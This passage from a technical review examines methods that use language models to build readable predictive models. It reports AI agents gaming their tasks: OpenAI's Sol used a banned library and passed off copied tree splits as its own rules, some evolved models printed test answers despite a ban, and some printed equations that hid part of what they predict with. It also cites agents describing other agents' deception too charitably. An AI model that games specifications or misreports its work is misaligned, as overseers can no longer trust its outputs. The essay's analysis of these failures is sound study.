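| Emotions in online comments | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The black box was clearly better on news topics, where the category names already make the task clear. The revised features did better on the other two tasks, but each test set had only about 100 cases, so the 2.3-point lead on emotions is a difference of about two comments.

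The credit result does not show that the language model added anything. The records were tables of numbers that a program had written out as text, and the revised features are mostly thresholds, such as a revolving debt burden above 40. CART finds such thresholds directly in a table, without making about 5,000 language-model calls. Butler and colleagues compared their method with word counts, but not with a tree or a logistic regression on the original numbers.

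When asked directly, Claude labelled 81% of applicants as risky, though only half were. Anyone could find this failure by counting the black box's predictions, though Butler and colleagues present it as one that readable features expose. They are more convincing when they warn that wrong answers can spoil a readable formula and that developers should measure the accuracy of the answers separately.

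*From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) has a language model score customer-service conversations from 0 to 4 on ten features, such as how far an identity check has progressed. The language model revises the features once, based on the mistakes of a classifier trained on the scores. With 60 training conversations, the method identified what the customer wanted in 47 of 54 test conversations, compared with 36 for a model using word counts. The comparison favours the language model, whose earlier training covered concepts such as refunds, while the word-count model was trained only on the 60 conversations.

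Wang also fitted a model of what a good reply should emphasise, approximated it with a small tree, and wrote the tree's seven paths as plain-language rules. A language model with these rules in its prompt wrote a successful reply in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 28 without them. The same language model judged the replies. The lines of a PECARN rule determine its output, but the language model has to interpret these rules, so someone who has read all seven still can't work out what it will write.

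### A tree that depends on who answers

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) arranges the questions in a decision tree. Each split has branches for yes, no and unknown, and a language model called the judge chooses among them. The fitting algorithm works much like CART but uses the judge's actual answers, including the wrong ones.

The main test gives the judge a written rule, such as "If you're new to tax credits you'll need to order a claim form", and a person's situation. The system has to decide whether the answer is yes, the answer is no, the rule is irrelevant, or more information is needed. On 8,276 test cases, the tree was right 67.7% of the time and used about three questions per case. The same judge, a commercial model called JEV, was right 68.2% of the time when asked for the decision directly. The tree is therefore almost as accurate, and a reader can see which answers led to each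 of its decisions.

A change of judge can ruin the tree. When JEV answered the questions in a tree fitted to another model's answers, accuracy was only 47.9%. On one question, asked about the same 5,243 cases, the two judges gave very different answers:

| Judge | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 199 | 5,044 | 0 |
| JEV | 2,156 | 1,843 | 1,244 |

The question's wording was the same, so a reader of the tree would have had no reason to expect the drop. Fitting a new tree to JEV's answers, with a smaller pool of questions, brought accuracy back to 64.4%, and questions written in response to its mistakes brought it to 67.7%. A hospital that uses such a model should therefore keep the language model at a fixed version, and refit and retest the formula or tree whenever that version changes.

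The tree also makes some faults easy to repair. On a task that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, Gao and colleagues raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.8% by adjusting how certain the judge had to be before an answer counted. They then raised accuracy to 86.2% by rewording 14 questions and retraining the judge on 83 corrected answers. In another test, a rule banned adverts that promise to make people taller, except those about children. Splitting this rule into one question about the promise and another about children cut false alarms from 24 to 5 among 65 adverts, but the tree then missed three violations that the single question had caught. For one of these, the judge had answered yes to the question about children, with a probability of 0.51, although the advert mentioned none. A reviewer could find that answer, change it to no and see the tree flag the violation.

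## Coding agents that write transparent models (2026)

A tree of questions can fail when a hospital changes the language model that answers them. A short program avoids this problem because it runs without a language model. If a language model writes the rule "age at least 65 and systolic blood pressure below 90" as a few lines of code, the code gives the same answer for the same patient every time. Predictive rules are unusual to program, though, because no specification defines the right rule and its quality can only be judged on new cases.

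### One rule per round

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, started from SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999. SLIPPER uses boosting to build a set of weighted rules. The new system, CLIPPER, keeps this procedure but has a language model write each rule as code. For a yes-or-no outcome it works like this:

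1. Start with a default rule that predicts the more common outcome, and weight the cases so that each outcome carries about half of the total.
2. Draw up to 100 cases, favouring those with more weight. Show them to the language model with their outcomes and ask for one rule that picks out a group of "yes" cases.
3. Run the rule on all the training cases. Let $p$ be the total weight of the matching cases whose outcome is yes, and $q$ the total for those whose outcome is no.
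4. Keep the rule if $\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}$ is higher than the same figure for a rule that matches everyone. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default.
5. Reweight the cases and repeat.

A rule that CLIPPER keeps gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite when $q$ is zero. CLIPPER then multiplies the weight of each matching case by $e^{-\alpha}$ if the rule was right about it and by $e^{\alpha}$ if it was wrong, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. To make a prediction, a user adds the weights of all the rules that match to the default score and answers yes if the total is positive.

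One of the published runs used 250 people from the census income data. Working back from its weights, 60 of them earned more than $50,000. The default score was −0.57. In the first round the language model could test up to six conditions on all the training cases before choosing, and it returned this rule: married, at least a bachelor's degree, at least 40 hours of work a week, and aged 30 or over. The rule matched 17 high earners and 6 other people, which gave $p = 0.141$ and $q = 0.016$. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, its weight is

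$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.143}{0.018} \approx 1.04$$

A person who matches this rule and no other scores −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, so the model predicts a high income. For the next round, the weights of the 17 high earners shrink to about a third and those of the six others nearly triple, so the next sample is more likely to include these mistakes.

The language model returned a worse rule than one it had already tested. The earlier rule, capital gains above $7,000, matched 12 high earners and nobody else. It scores 0.32 on the measure in step 4, while the returned rule scores 0.25. The language model has another chance to find the better rule in later rounds.

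### How strong was the 1999 method?

Before building CLIPPER, Kumar and colleagues tested 12 transparent learners on eight datasets, with up to five training sizes and ten repeats, for a total of 4,510 runs. They report that SLIPPER ranked first and CORELS, the optimal rule-list method, ranked second. But this ranking excludes the methods they class as ensembles, including FIGS, trees with hierarchical shrinkage, RuleFit, and a boosted model of just 15 one-split trees. The table shows average errors on the seven larger datasets.

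| Method | 250 cases | 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| 15 boosted one-split trees | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| SLIPPER | 23.9% | 22.0% |
| CORELS | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| FIGS | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| Tree with hierarchical shrinkage | 26.6% | 22.8% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 23.2% | 21.7% |

FIGS tied with SLIPPER at 1,200 cases but did worse at 250. The shrunken tree was behind at both sizes, although shrinkage should help most when data are scarce. The comparison did not include the same tree without shrinkage, so it doesn't show whether shrinkage helped or hurt.

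The 15 one-split trees were about as accurate as CLIPPER and are also easy to read. Each tests a single input, so together they form a small additive model. So CLIPPER's lead over "established rule learners" does not extend to every simple model in the study.

These averages also include results that are a poor measure of skill. In one dataset, about 5% of the people had a stroke. Predicting that nobody will have one gives an error of 4.9%, and no method did better than that with 1,200 cases.

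### What the language model adds

The fairest test of the language model gives both rule writers the same 100 cases in each round. With 1,200 training cases to draw from, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%, and CLIPPER had the lower error at all nine training sizes. But SLIPPER can search all 1,200 cases at once, which lowered its error to 22.0%. In earlier tests on other datasets, the language model's error rose slightly as the sample it was shown grew from 100 to 400 cases.

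Adding a table of hints to the prompt did help. The table listed the best single test for each input, as found by SLIPPER's search. With it, CLIPPER beat the full-data version of SLIPPER at eight of nine sizes, losing only at 2,000 cases. The most accurate version is therefore a hybrid in which SLIPPER does the counting and the language model combines the results into rules.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that the language model benefits from using the meaning of the columns, so they replaced the names of the datasets, inputs and categories with codes such as "a01". With 250 cases, average error across all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, which is worse than the 23.1% for SLIPPER, the 1999 search method. The effect varied a lot between datasets. Error rose by 3.3 points for predicting whether water is safe to drink and fell by 2.2 points for predicting who goes to college. Replacing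 the names also makes a famous dataset harder to recognise, so some of the original advantage could have come from the model having memorised the data.

The median number of rules per set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the version and the amount of data. Most sets are short enough to read, but one had 74 rules, and each rule can combine several tests. A reader also has to know the rules' weights, because one strong rule can outweigh two weak ones.

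### Rules for text

CLIPPER's lead was much larger on five datasets of spam messages and product, film and restaurant reviews. With 750 training texts, its average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for a tree with hierarchical shrinkage. Most of this lead came from choosing better words. CLIPPER could also use regular expressions (patterns for matching text), while SLIPPER could only test whether a word was present, but CLIPPER's error rose only to 16.4% when it was limited to the same word tests. A language model can associate "refund" with negative reviews even if no training review contains the word.

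These are old public datasets, so the language model may have seen them. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training data ended. The task was to recognise papers that use machine learning. With 750 abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. CLIPPER's error was 9.0% when it used only word tests, so its advantage here depended on patterns that SLIPPER could not use. Results were mixed on choosing which of 55 medical calculators to use for a patient note. CLIPPER was more accurate at the two middle training sizes, scoring 23.9% against SLIPPER's 18.6% when trained on 220 notes. It was less accurate at the smallest size and at the largest, where it scored 28.5% against SLIPPER's 30.9%.

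CLIPPER did far better at a more modest medical task, reading values such as sodium or heart rate out of notes. Each rule is a small program that returns a number, and the rules vote. CLIPPER found 91.4% of the requested values, and 96.1% of the values it returned were correct. Rules that the researchers wrote with help from Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, found 93.7% of the values, and 97.0% of those they returned were correct. A hospital could use such programs to turn notes into table columns without running a language model on every patient's notes. If a value is wrong, a programmer can find the line that produced it, although the rules for one quantity typically run to about 80 lines.

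### Agents that fetched the old algorithms

CLIPPER's language model writes only the next rule, and the surrounding program does the rest. When the same model wrote the whole classifier at once, the error at 1,200 cases was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% when it wrote one rule at a time. Both versions could test conditions on the full data. The choice of language model mattered less. Six models, from the small open-weight Qwen 3.5 9B to Anthropic's Sonnet 5, had errors between 23.3% and 24.8% with 250 cases.

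Kumar and colleagues also gave the entire job to general coding agents, which could examine all 250 cases and run their own scripts. The instructions asked for a short sequence of if-then rules with no imported software. OpenAI's Sol installed a machine-learning library anyway in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer as if-then rules. The submitted code met every written requirement but didn't show where the rules had come from.

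Sol's average error was 20.7%. When the researchers explicitly banned existing learning algorithms, it rose to 22.9%. On the same training data, CLIPPER had an error of 23.5% and SLIPPER 24.3%. About two-thirds of the increase under the ban came from the drinking-water data, and each dataset had only three runs.

The researchers call this specification gaming because they wanted to measure how well a language model writes rules by itself. A bank or hospital would have no reason to object, since a copied tree is as easy to read as an invented one and was more accurate. The result suggests that people who want a transparent model should let the agent use the old algorithms and then test what it produces.

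### Models for a machine reader

The rules described so far were designed for people to read. If coding agents increasingly analyse data themselves, a model's main reader may be a language model instead. Singh and colleagues' *Agentic-imodels* project, which tested how well a language model understands printed models, also searched for new kinds of model that it could read more easily.

The search needs a score for readability. A test starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise. The program fits a model to the data and prints it as text, for instance as

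$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

GPT-4o receives only this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, how much a change in one input would change the output, or what input would produce a given output. For this equation, GPT-4o failed a question of the last kind, although the text contained all the information needed to answer it.

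The search used 43 of the 200 tests and left out the other 157 to check whether the results would generalise. The tests are a machine version of the experiments in which people worked out models' outputs by hand. They cost far less, but as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown that people find the same models easy to work through.

In each round of the search, a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits a Python file that defines how a model fits data, makes predictions and prints itself. A program measures the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its readability on the 43 tests, and the agent records both scores and tries another idea. The agent's prompt included instructions to be creative and never stop. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

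The researchers compared accuracy by ranking all these models and 16 existing ones on each dataset, then converting each model's average rank to a scale from 0 (best) to 1. TabPFN, the neural network for tables, had a rank of 0.16 but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. The most readable existing models passed up to 69%, with ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. An evolved model called HingeEBM seemed to avoid this trade-off, with a rank of 0.19 while passing 71% of the tests.

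Some runs gamed the tests by producing models that printed answers to the 43 questions as part of their own description, although the prompt forbade it. The researchers caught these models by their much lower scores on the held-out tests. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65. This slightly overstates how well the tests agree, because removing the models whose scores disagreed most is bound to raise the correlation.

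### Better reports from data-analysis agents

Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the evolved models to agents working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. GPT-4o scored the agents' reports from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the experts' analyses.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 7.5 | 73% |
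| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8% |

All four agents improved on average, and the weaker ones improved most. Recommending imodels or InterpretML to them in the same words changed their scores by less than 4%, so a package recommendation alone does not explain the gains. The new package came with its own guide for agents, which may have contributed.

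One of the largest gains was on a question about gender and mortgage approval, where the score of the agent using Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. HingeEBM prints a coefficient for every input, which showed the agents that gender had a small effect. But these coefficients only loosely match the underlying model, which limits their reliability.

### An equation that leaves out part of the model

HingeEBM makes its predictions in two stages. The first adds up lines that can change slope at certain values of each input. If this leaves enough of the pattern unexplained, the second stage fits an explainable boosting machine to what remains. The printed text omits the second stage and reduces the first to one slope per input. Its heading is "Ridge Regression", the name of a different and much simpler model.

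Singh and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which the output rises by 1.5 for each unit of $x_2$ above zero, but by only 0.3 below zero. The model prints

$$y = 1.97x_0 + 0.52x_1 + 1.54x_2 - 0.12$$

If $x_2$ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the equation gives about −3.2. The true formula gives −0.6, and a model that has learned the bend will predict a similar value. A reader who trusts the equation would be off by about 2.6, far more than the noise in the data, which has a standard deviation of 0.3.

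The printed equation is therefore a surrogate for the model, and it has the weakness that Rudin criticised in explanations of black boxes. It is arguably worse than a SHAP chart, because readers are more likely to mistake it for the model itself.

The headline result also combines a score for the full model with a score for its printed equation. The rank of 0.19 measures the full model's predictions on real data, while the 71% measures how well GPT-4o can answer questions from the printed equation, mostly on artificial data from simple formulas. Neither score measures how closely the equation matches the model's predictions on the 65 real datasets. Several of the other evolved models have the same problem.

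| Model | Rank | Tests passed | What it prints | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | A linear equation | Bent lines and a hidden EBM |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | Additive effects | An additive model and a hidden random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | A short formula | Boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | A short formula | Apparently the same formula |
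| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | A tree with four leaves | The same tree |

The last two rows are a fairer measure of what the search achieved. SparseSignedBasisPursuit is more accurate and easier to read than the older readable models, but much less accurate than TabPFN. Most of the apparent success in avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and readability came from using one model for the predictions and another for the text.

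The scoring made this likely because the agent had to raise two numbers, and the easiest way was to separate the parts that each one measured. Printing the test answers was a cruder way to exploit the same flaw in the scoring. Measuring accuracy with the printed formula alone would remove the incentive.

The readability score also depends on which language model reads the text. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, HingeEBM's score fell to 50%, and the scores of the EBM and TabPFN fell to almost zero. When the text lacked the necessary information, GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly, whereas GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer, which is better for a doctor or a court.

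### Clinical rules from ten patients

Background knowledge should be most useful in medicine when there are few patients to learn from. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a diagnostic rule from a statistical summary of each input in the training data and a table of background knowledge. The language model filled in the table from the inputs' names alone, giving each input's expected effect, a medical reason and a suggested threshold.

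The language model writes a first version as a Python function and revises it in small steps. For each revision, it receives some of the patients the current version misclassifies, including some the previous version classified correctly. A program keeps every working version and picks the one that performs best on a separate validation set. In one run, the first version identified about 95% of true cases but correctly ruled out only 15% of the others, and nine revisions corrected most of this imbalance.

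Xu and colleagues tested the method on two prediction tasks, each with equal numbers of positive and negative patients. One task was to predict depression from blood chemistry in the UK Biobank, and the other used private critical-care records. The table shows the share of test patients each method classified correctly for each number of training patients.

| Method | Depression, 10 | Depression, 3,000 | Critical care, 10 | Critical care, 3,000 |
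|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 53.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| CORELS | 47.8% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 71.3% |
| EBM | 53.1% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 73.9% |
| XGBoost | 52.9% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 75.2% |

With ten patients, the written rules were the most accurate of all 11 methods on the critical-care data, while every method was close to guessing on depression. With 3,000 patients, the written rules fell behind other methods on both tasks, including the EBM, which is also transparent.

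The "ten patients" figure is also misleading, because the program chose the final version using another 1,000 patients whose outcomes it knew. A hospital with only ten records could not do this, and one with 1,010 could train an EBM on most of them.

Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, F1, which combines the share of true cases a rule catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On depression with ten patients, their method scored 0.623 and CORELS 0.411. But when half the patients are positive, a rule that labels every patient positive scores 0.667. Their method tends to predict depression, which raises its F1. It correctly classified 78% of the depressed patients but only 29% of the others.

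They also trained the methods on groups of very unequal size, with up to 50 patients in one for each patient in the other. Most of the conventional models then gave nearly everyone the same prediction, while the written rules usually still separated the two groups. This comparison puts the conventional models at a disadvantage because they had to use a fixed cut-off of 50%. Moving the cut-off is a standard remedy and could have recovered much of their performance.

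Written rules may be more useful when a hospital changes what it records. In a simulated example, a hospital stopped recording one set of signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and began recording another. The language model revised the old rule using data from 40 new patients. The revised rule was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a rule written from scratch, so starting from the old rule did not improve accuracy. But a doctor can compare the old and new code line by line to see what changed.

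### Trees from a list of rules

Language models can also help build trees from a few labelled cases. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, found that language models write individual tests, such as "age at least 20", more reliably than whole paths through a tree. CLIPPER likewise got better results from one rule at a time. The paper also found that language models predict much less accurately without the names of the inputs. CLIPPER also did worse when the names were scrambled.

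Their method, LLMT, has three stages:

1. The language model receives the names and types of the inputs, but no cases. It writes a list of tests and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
2. An ordinary program arranges the tests into a tree. At each split it starts with the tests of highest confidence and picks the one that most reduces the Gini impurity of the labelled cases.
3. The language model reviews the path to each leaf. If it is confident enough that the leaf's label is wrong, the program changes the label.

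Qiu and colleagues compared this with 17 other methods on 11 datasets and report consistent gains in accuracy when labelled cases are few. They also prove a limit on how much worse a tree can do on new cases than on its training cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference in error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\left((2^d-1)\ln K + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the depth of the tree, $K$ is the number of tests on the list and $n$ is the number of labelled cases. Suppose a tree has three levels, the list has 30 tests, and there are 16 labelled cases. With $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is about 1.85, which guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 5,500 cases. The formula is more useful for showing why the trees should be shallow, since each extra level roughly doubles the first term.

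Like hierarchical shrinkage, LLMT's third stage corrects leaves that contain too few cases. Shrinkage uses only the data, but LLMT may replace a leaf's label with the language model's prediction, even if that prediction contradicts every labelled case in the leaf. The finished tree doesn't show which labels were replaced, so a doctor who wants to check a leaf also needs a record of how many patients it contained and whether the language model changed its label.

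Singh and colleagues cite transformers that other researchers trained to take in a table of data and output a decision tree or an additive model directly, without a separate fitting step.

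## Rules copied from language models, and language models built to be readable (2025–2026)

In the work described so far, language models supplied phrases, answers or code to a separate transparent model. But companies also use language models directly, for example to filter spam or flag abusive comments. Some researchers now try to reproduce such a model's decisions with a short rule. Others build named concepts into the language model itself.

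### Copying a classifier with J-Miner

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, into a separate classifier for each of several tasks. Six of the classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text message is spam, a comment is toxic or a headline is sarcastic. J-Miner then copies each classifier:

1. Run a text through the classifier. At every word and in each of the last ten layers, translate the internal numbers into the three vocabulary words they point to most strongly.
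2. Collect these words into one list for the whole text, leaving out giveaways such as "toxic".
3. For each word, compare how often it is on the list when the classifier's decision is yes and when it is no. Keep the 16 words with the largest gaps.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's decision from which of the 16 words are on the list.

The gap in step 3 shows how well a word would do by itself. If it is on the list for a share $\pi_1$ of the "yes" texts and $\pi_0$ of the "no" texts, the best rule using only this word has a fidelity, averaged over the two groups, of

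$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|\pi_1 - \pi_0|$$

A word listed for 70% of the texts the classifier calls toxic and 10% of the others would reach 80%.

On new texts, one-word rules matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and 16-word rules matched 88.8%. The match rate for 16-word rules ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Using 64 words raised the rate for sarcasm to 82.8%.

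For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted rules to 16 words that occur in the texts. These rules matched 92.3% of the spam decisions, so there is little need to look inside a spam filter. For toxicity, they matched only 61.0% of the decisions, compared with 90.5% for J-Miner.

### Signals that are not in the text

J-Miner's 16 words are names for signals inside the classifier and usually don't appear in the text. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the signal "amazing" was active at the word "soooo". The signals "bad" and "worse" were also active and outweighed it, so the rule labeled the tweet negative, as the classifier did.

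A reader can check this sum but not its inputs, because nobody can tell from the tweet that "amazing" was active. When a language model answers questions about a patient's note, a doctor can at least compare the answers with the note.

To test whether the signals matter, Gao and colleagues found the signal that contributed most to the rule's score for each text and deleted the words where it was active. The classifier's own score moved in the direction the rule predicted in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, the signal "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them reversed the verdict. The signals are clearly connected to the decisions, but the rule still failed to predict the direction in about four cases in ten.

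### Fidelity and accuracy in 1,000 decisions

On average, the original classifiers were right about 92.0% of the texts and the 16-word rules about 86.3%. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 decisions, the original classifier would therefore be right in about 57 more of the disagreements than the rule would.

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
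|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 835 | 85 | 920 |
| Classifier wrong | 27 | 53 | 80 |
| Total | 862 | 138 | 1,000 |

The rule and the classifier disagree on 85 + 27 = 112 decisions, or about one in nine, and the rule is wrong as an explanation of those decisions. Using the rule in place of the classifier would raise the number of mistakes from 80 to 138.

The rule repeats 53 of the classifier's 80 mistakes. Those 53 count as successes if the rule is meant to explain the classifier, but as failures if it is meant to replace it. The opposite is true of the 27 mistakes the rule doesn't repeat.

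The rules also explain the classifiers' mistakes less well than their correct decisions. They agreed with the classifiers on about 91% of the texts the classifiers got right, but reproduced only 186 of the 281 mistakes (66%) across the six tasks. Someone who uses a rule to investigate a mistake will therefore get a wrong account about a third of the time.

Even the shared mistakes seem to come mostly from the signals rather than from copying. When Gao and colleagues kept the same signals but fitted the weights to the true labels, the new rules still made 179 of the 281 shared mistakes. In those cases, the signals seem to lead to the wrong answer whichever labels are used to fit the weights.

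### Running the rule without the classifier

The rule can't replace the classifier by itself, because it needs the classifier to produce the signals. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller text model, with 33 million parameters, to predict from the text which of the 16 signals would be active. They then applied the unchanged rule to these predictions. This standalone version matched 91.1% of the original classifier's decisions, or 93.3% when the small model was also trained on those decisions.

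Both figures are higher than the 88.8% the rule reached with the real signals, even though the small model predicted all 16 signals correctly for fewer than one text in five. It got about four signals wrong per text, but most of its errors pushed the rule's score toward the original verdict. For the *Twilight* tweet, one version missed "amazing" and added seven negative signals that had not been active. This lowered the score from −2.3 to −8.8, so the rule reached the same verdict for different reasons.

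This resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models. The rule appears to combine 16 separate pieces of evidence, but the small model partly computes the verdict before the rule is applied. Also training the small model on the original model's verdicts made the final decisions more faithful but the predicted signals less accurate.

Gao and colleagues also trained the same small model to copy the verdicts directly, without a rule, and it matched 92.8% of the decisions. Most of the benefit of the standalone version therefore comes from the small model, which is about 24 times smaller than the original. The small model is also a black box, so only the final sum is readable.

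### Building concepts into a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, at the company Guide Labs. An ordinary language model represents the text around each position as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns this into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Steerling splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts just before the last layer:

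$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is a list of numbers that represents a named concept, and $k_i$ is its activation, from 0 to 1. $U_j$ and $u_j$ do the same for unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a word $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

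where $W_y$ holds the last layer's weights for that word. In an invented example, the word "penalty" gets a score of 3.5:

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Criminal law (named) | 0.1 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Residual | | | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +3.5 |

A reader can see that football contributed exactly 1.8, whereas a surrogate would only approximate its contribution. But any hidden state can be split exactly like this, because the residual contains whatever the concepts miss. The split is useful only if the named concepts account for much of the score and their names are accurate.

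Madsen and colleagues got the concept names by extracting tags from millions of documents and merging them into more than 33,000 concepts. A separate classifier labelled the training text with these concepts, and Steerling learned to predict the labels and the words together. Randomly removing parts of the residual during training encouraged Steerling to rely on the concepts instead. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at any position in the text.

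### How much of the model has a name

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores, measured by the absolute size of the contributions, and the residual accounts for the rest. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the named share could be much lower. In the "penalty" example, concepts account for 86% of the score, but named concepts account for only 60%. The team kept the residual because removing it weakened the model too much.

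A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Names can also be incomplete in ways this test would miss. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to a word's score would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand it.

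A more demanding test is to turn a concept up and see whether the text changes to match. In the first full version of the model, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After they trained the model to respond to such changes, a combined score for how clearly the concept appears and how fluent the text is rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. With the first version, simply describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

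The split also covers only the last step. The concept module makes up about 4% of the parameters. An ordinary neural network, which is still a black box, determines how active each concept is, so the split cannot explain why "football" was active at 0.9. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

### The cost in performance

The best evidence on cost comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without the concept module on the same data. Over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power, the module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Comparing the full model with other open models is less informative:

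| Model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of the other models on average. That average includes two models from 2023 that Steerling beats, and Steerling trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. But the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Steerling's training data contained little mathematics or code at first, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. All seven models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so it is still unknown how much performance a leading model would lose if it were built this way.

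### Concept bottlenecks in text classifiers

CB-LLM, a concept-bottleneck language model that Chung-En Sun and colleagues published in 2025, preceded Steerling. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), explains that CB-LLM also combines named concepts with an unnamed channel. Its training is designed to remove any information about the named concepts from the unnamed channel, so that the model can't bypass them. The survey treats such side channels as a compromise that gives up some faithfulness to make the model more capable.

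*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) adds concepts to existing language models. A small module attached to each of several layers compresses that layer's output into a short list of numbers, and the final classifier uses only these numbers. After training, a language model proposes a name for each number from the phrases that activate it most, so the names are themselves post-hoc explanations.

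These designs classify text almost as well as ordinary models. On news articles with four topics, an ordinary fine-tuned model was right 94.8% of the time, CB-LLM 94.5% and the adapters 94.4%. On toxic comments, the adapters had an F1 of 0.708, compared with 0.716 for an ordinary model. Removing the ten numbers that most supported a toxic verdict lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average, while removing ten random ones lowered it by 0.003. The classifier clearly depends on these numbers, but that doesn't show that their names are right.

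### Text patterns in a safety review

Safety researchers sometimes prefer plain rules to a language model's judgment. Kumar and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's 2026 review of a hacking incident, in which researchers used AI agents to help design simple text patterns for sorting messages. The review also found that language-model agents tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. Text patterns avoid this bias, and anyone can rerun them and see what matched, but they miss the same idea when it is worded differently. J-Miner's comparison suggests that this limitation matters more for toxicity than for spam, since words in the text were enough to reproduce most spam decisions but far fewer toxicity decisions.

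### No short rule for open-ended text

J-Miner has succeeded only on tasks with a few possible answers, and it can do poorly even with three. On a hate speech detection task that sorts posts into three classes, its 16-word rule matched only 66.0% of the classifier's decisions, barely more than the 65.3% matched using words in the text.

Ranjbar and colleagues removed one verb from each sentence and had a language model fill the gap from its whole vocabulary. The right verb was among the model's top five guesses 75.7% of the time with the adapters and 81.0% without them. The verb model typically had about 546 of its 768 numbers active, compared with about 22 for the toxicity classifier. Few people could follow that many numbers, even to understand the choice of a single word.

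Errors also accumulate over longer texts. If a rule matched a language model's choice of each word 88.8% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a run of 20 words only about 9% of the time. After the first mismatch, the rule and the model would be continuing different texts.

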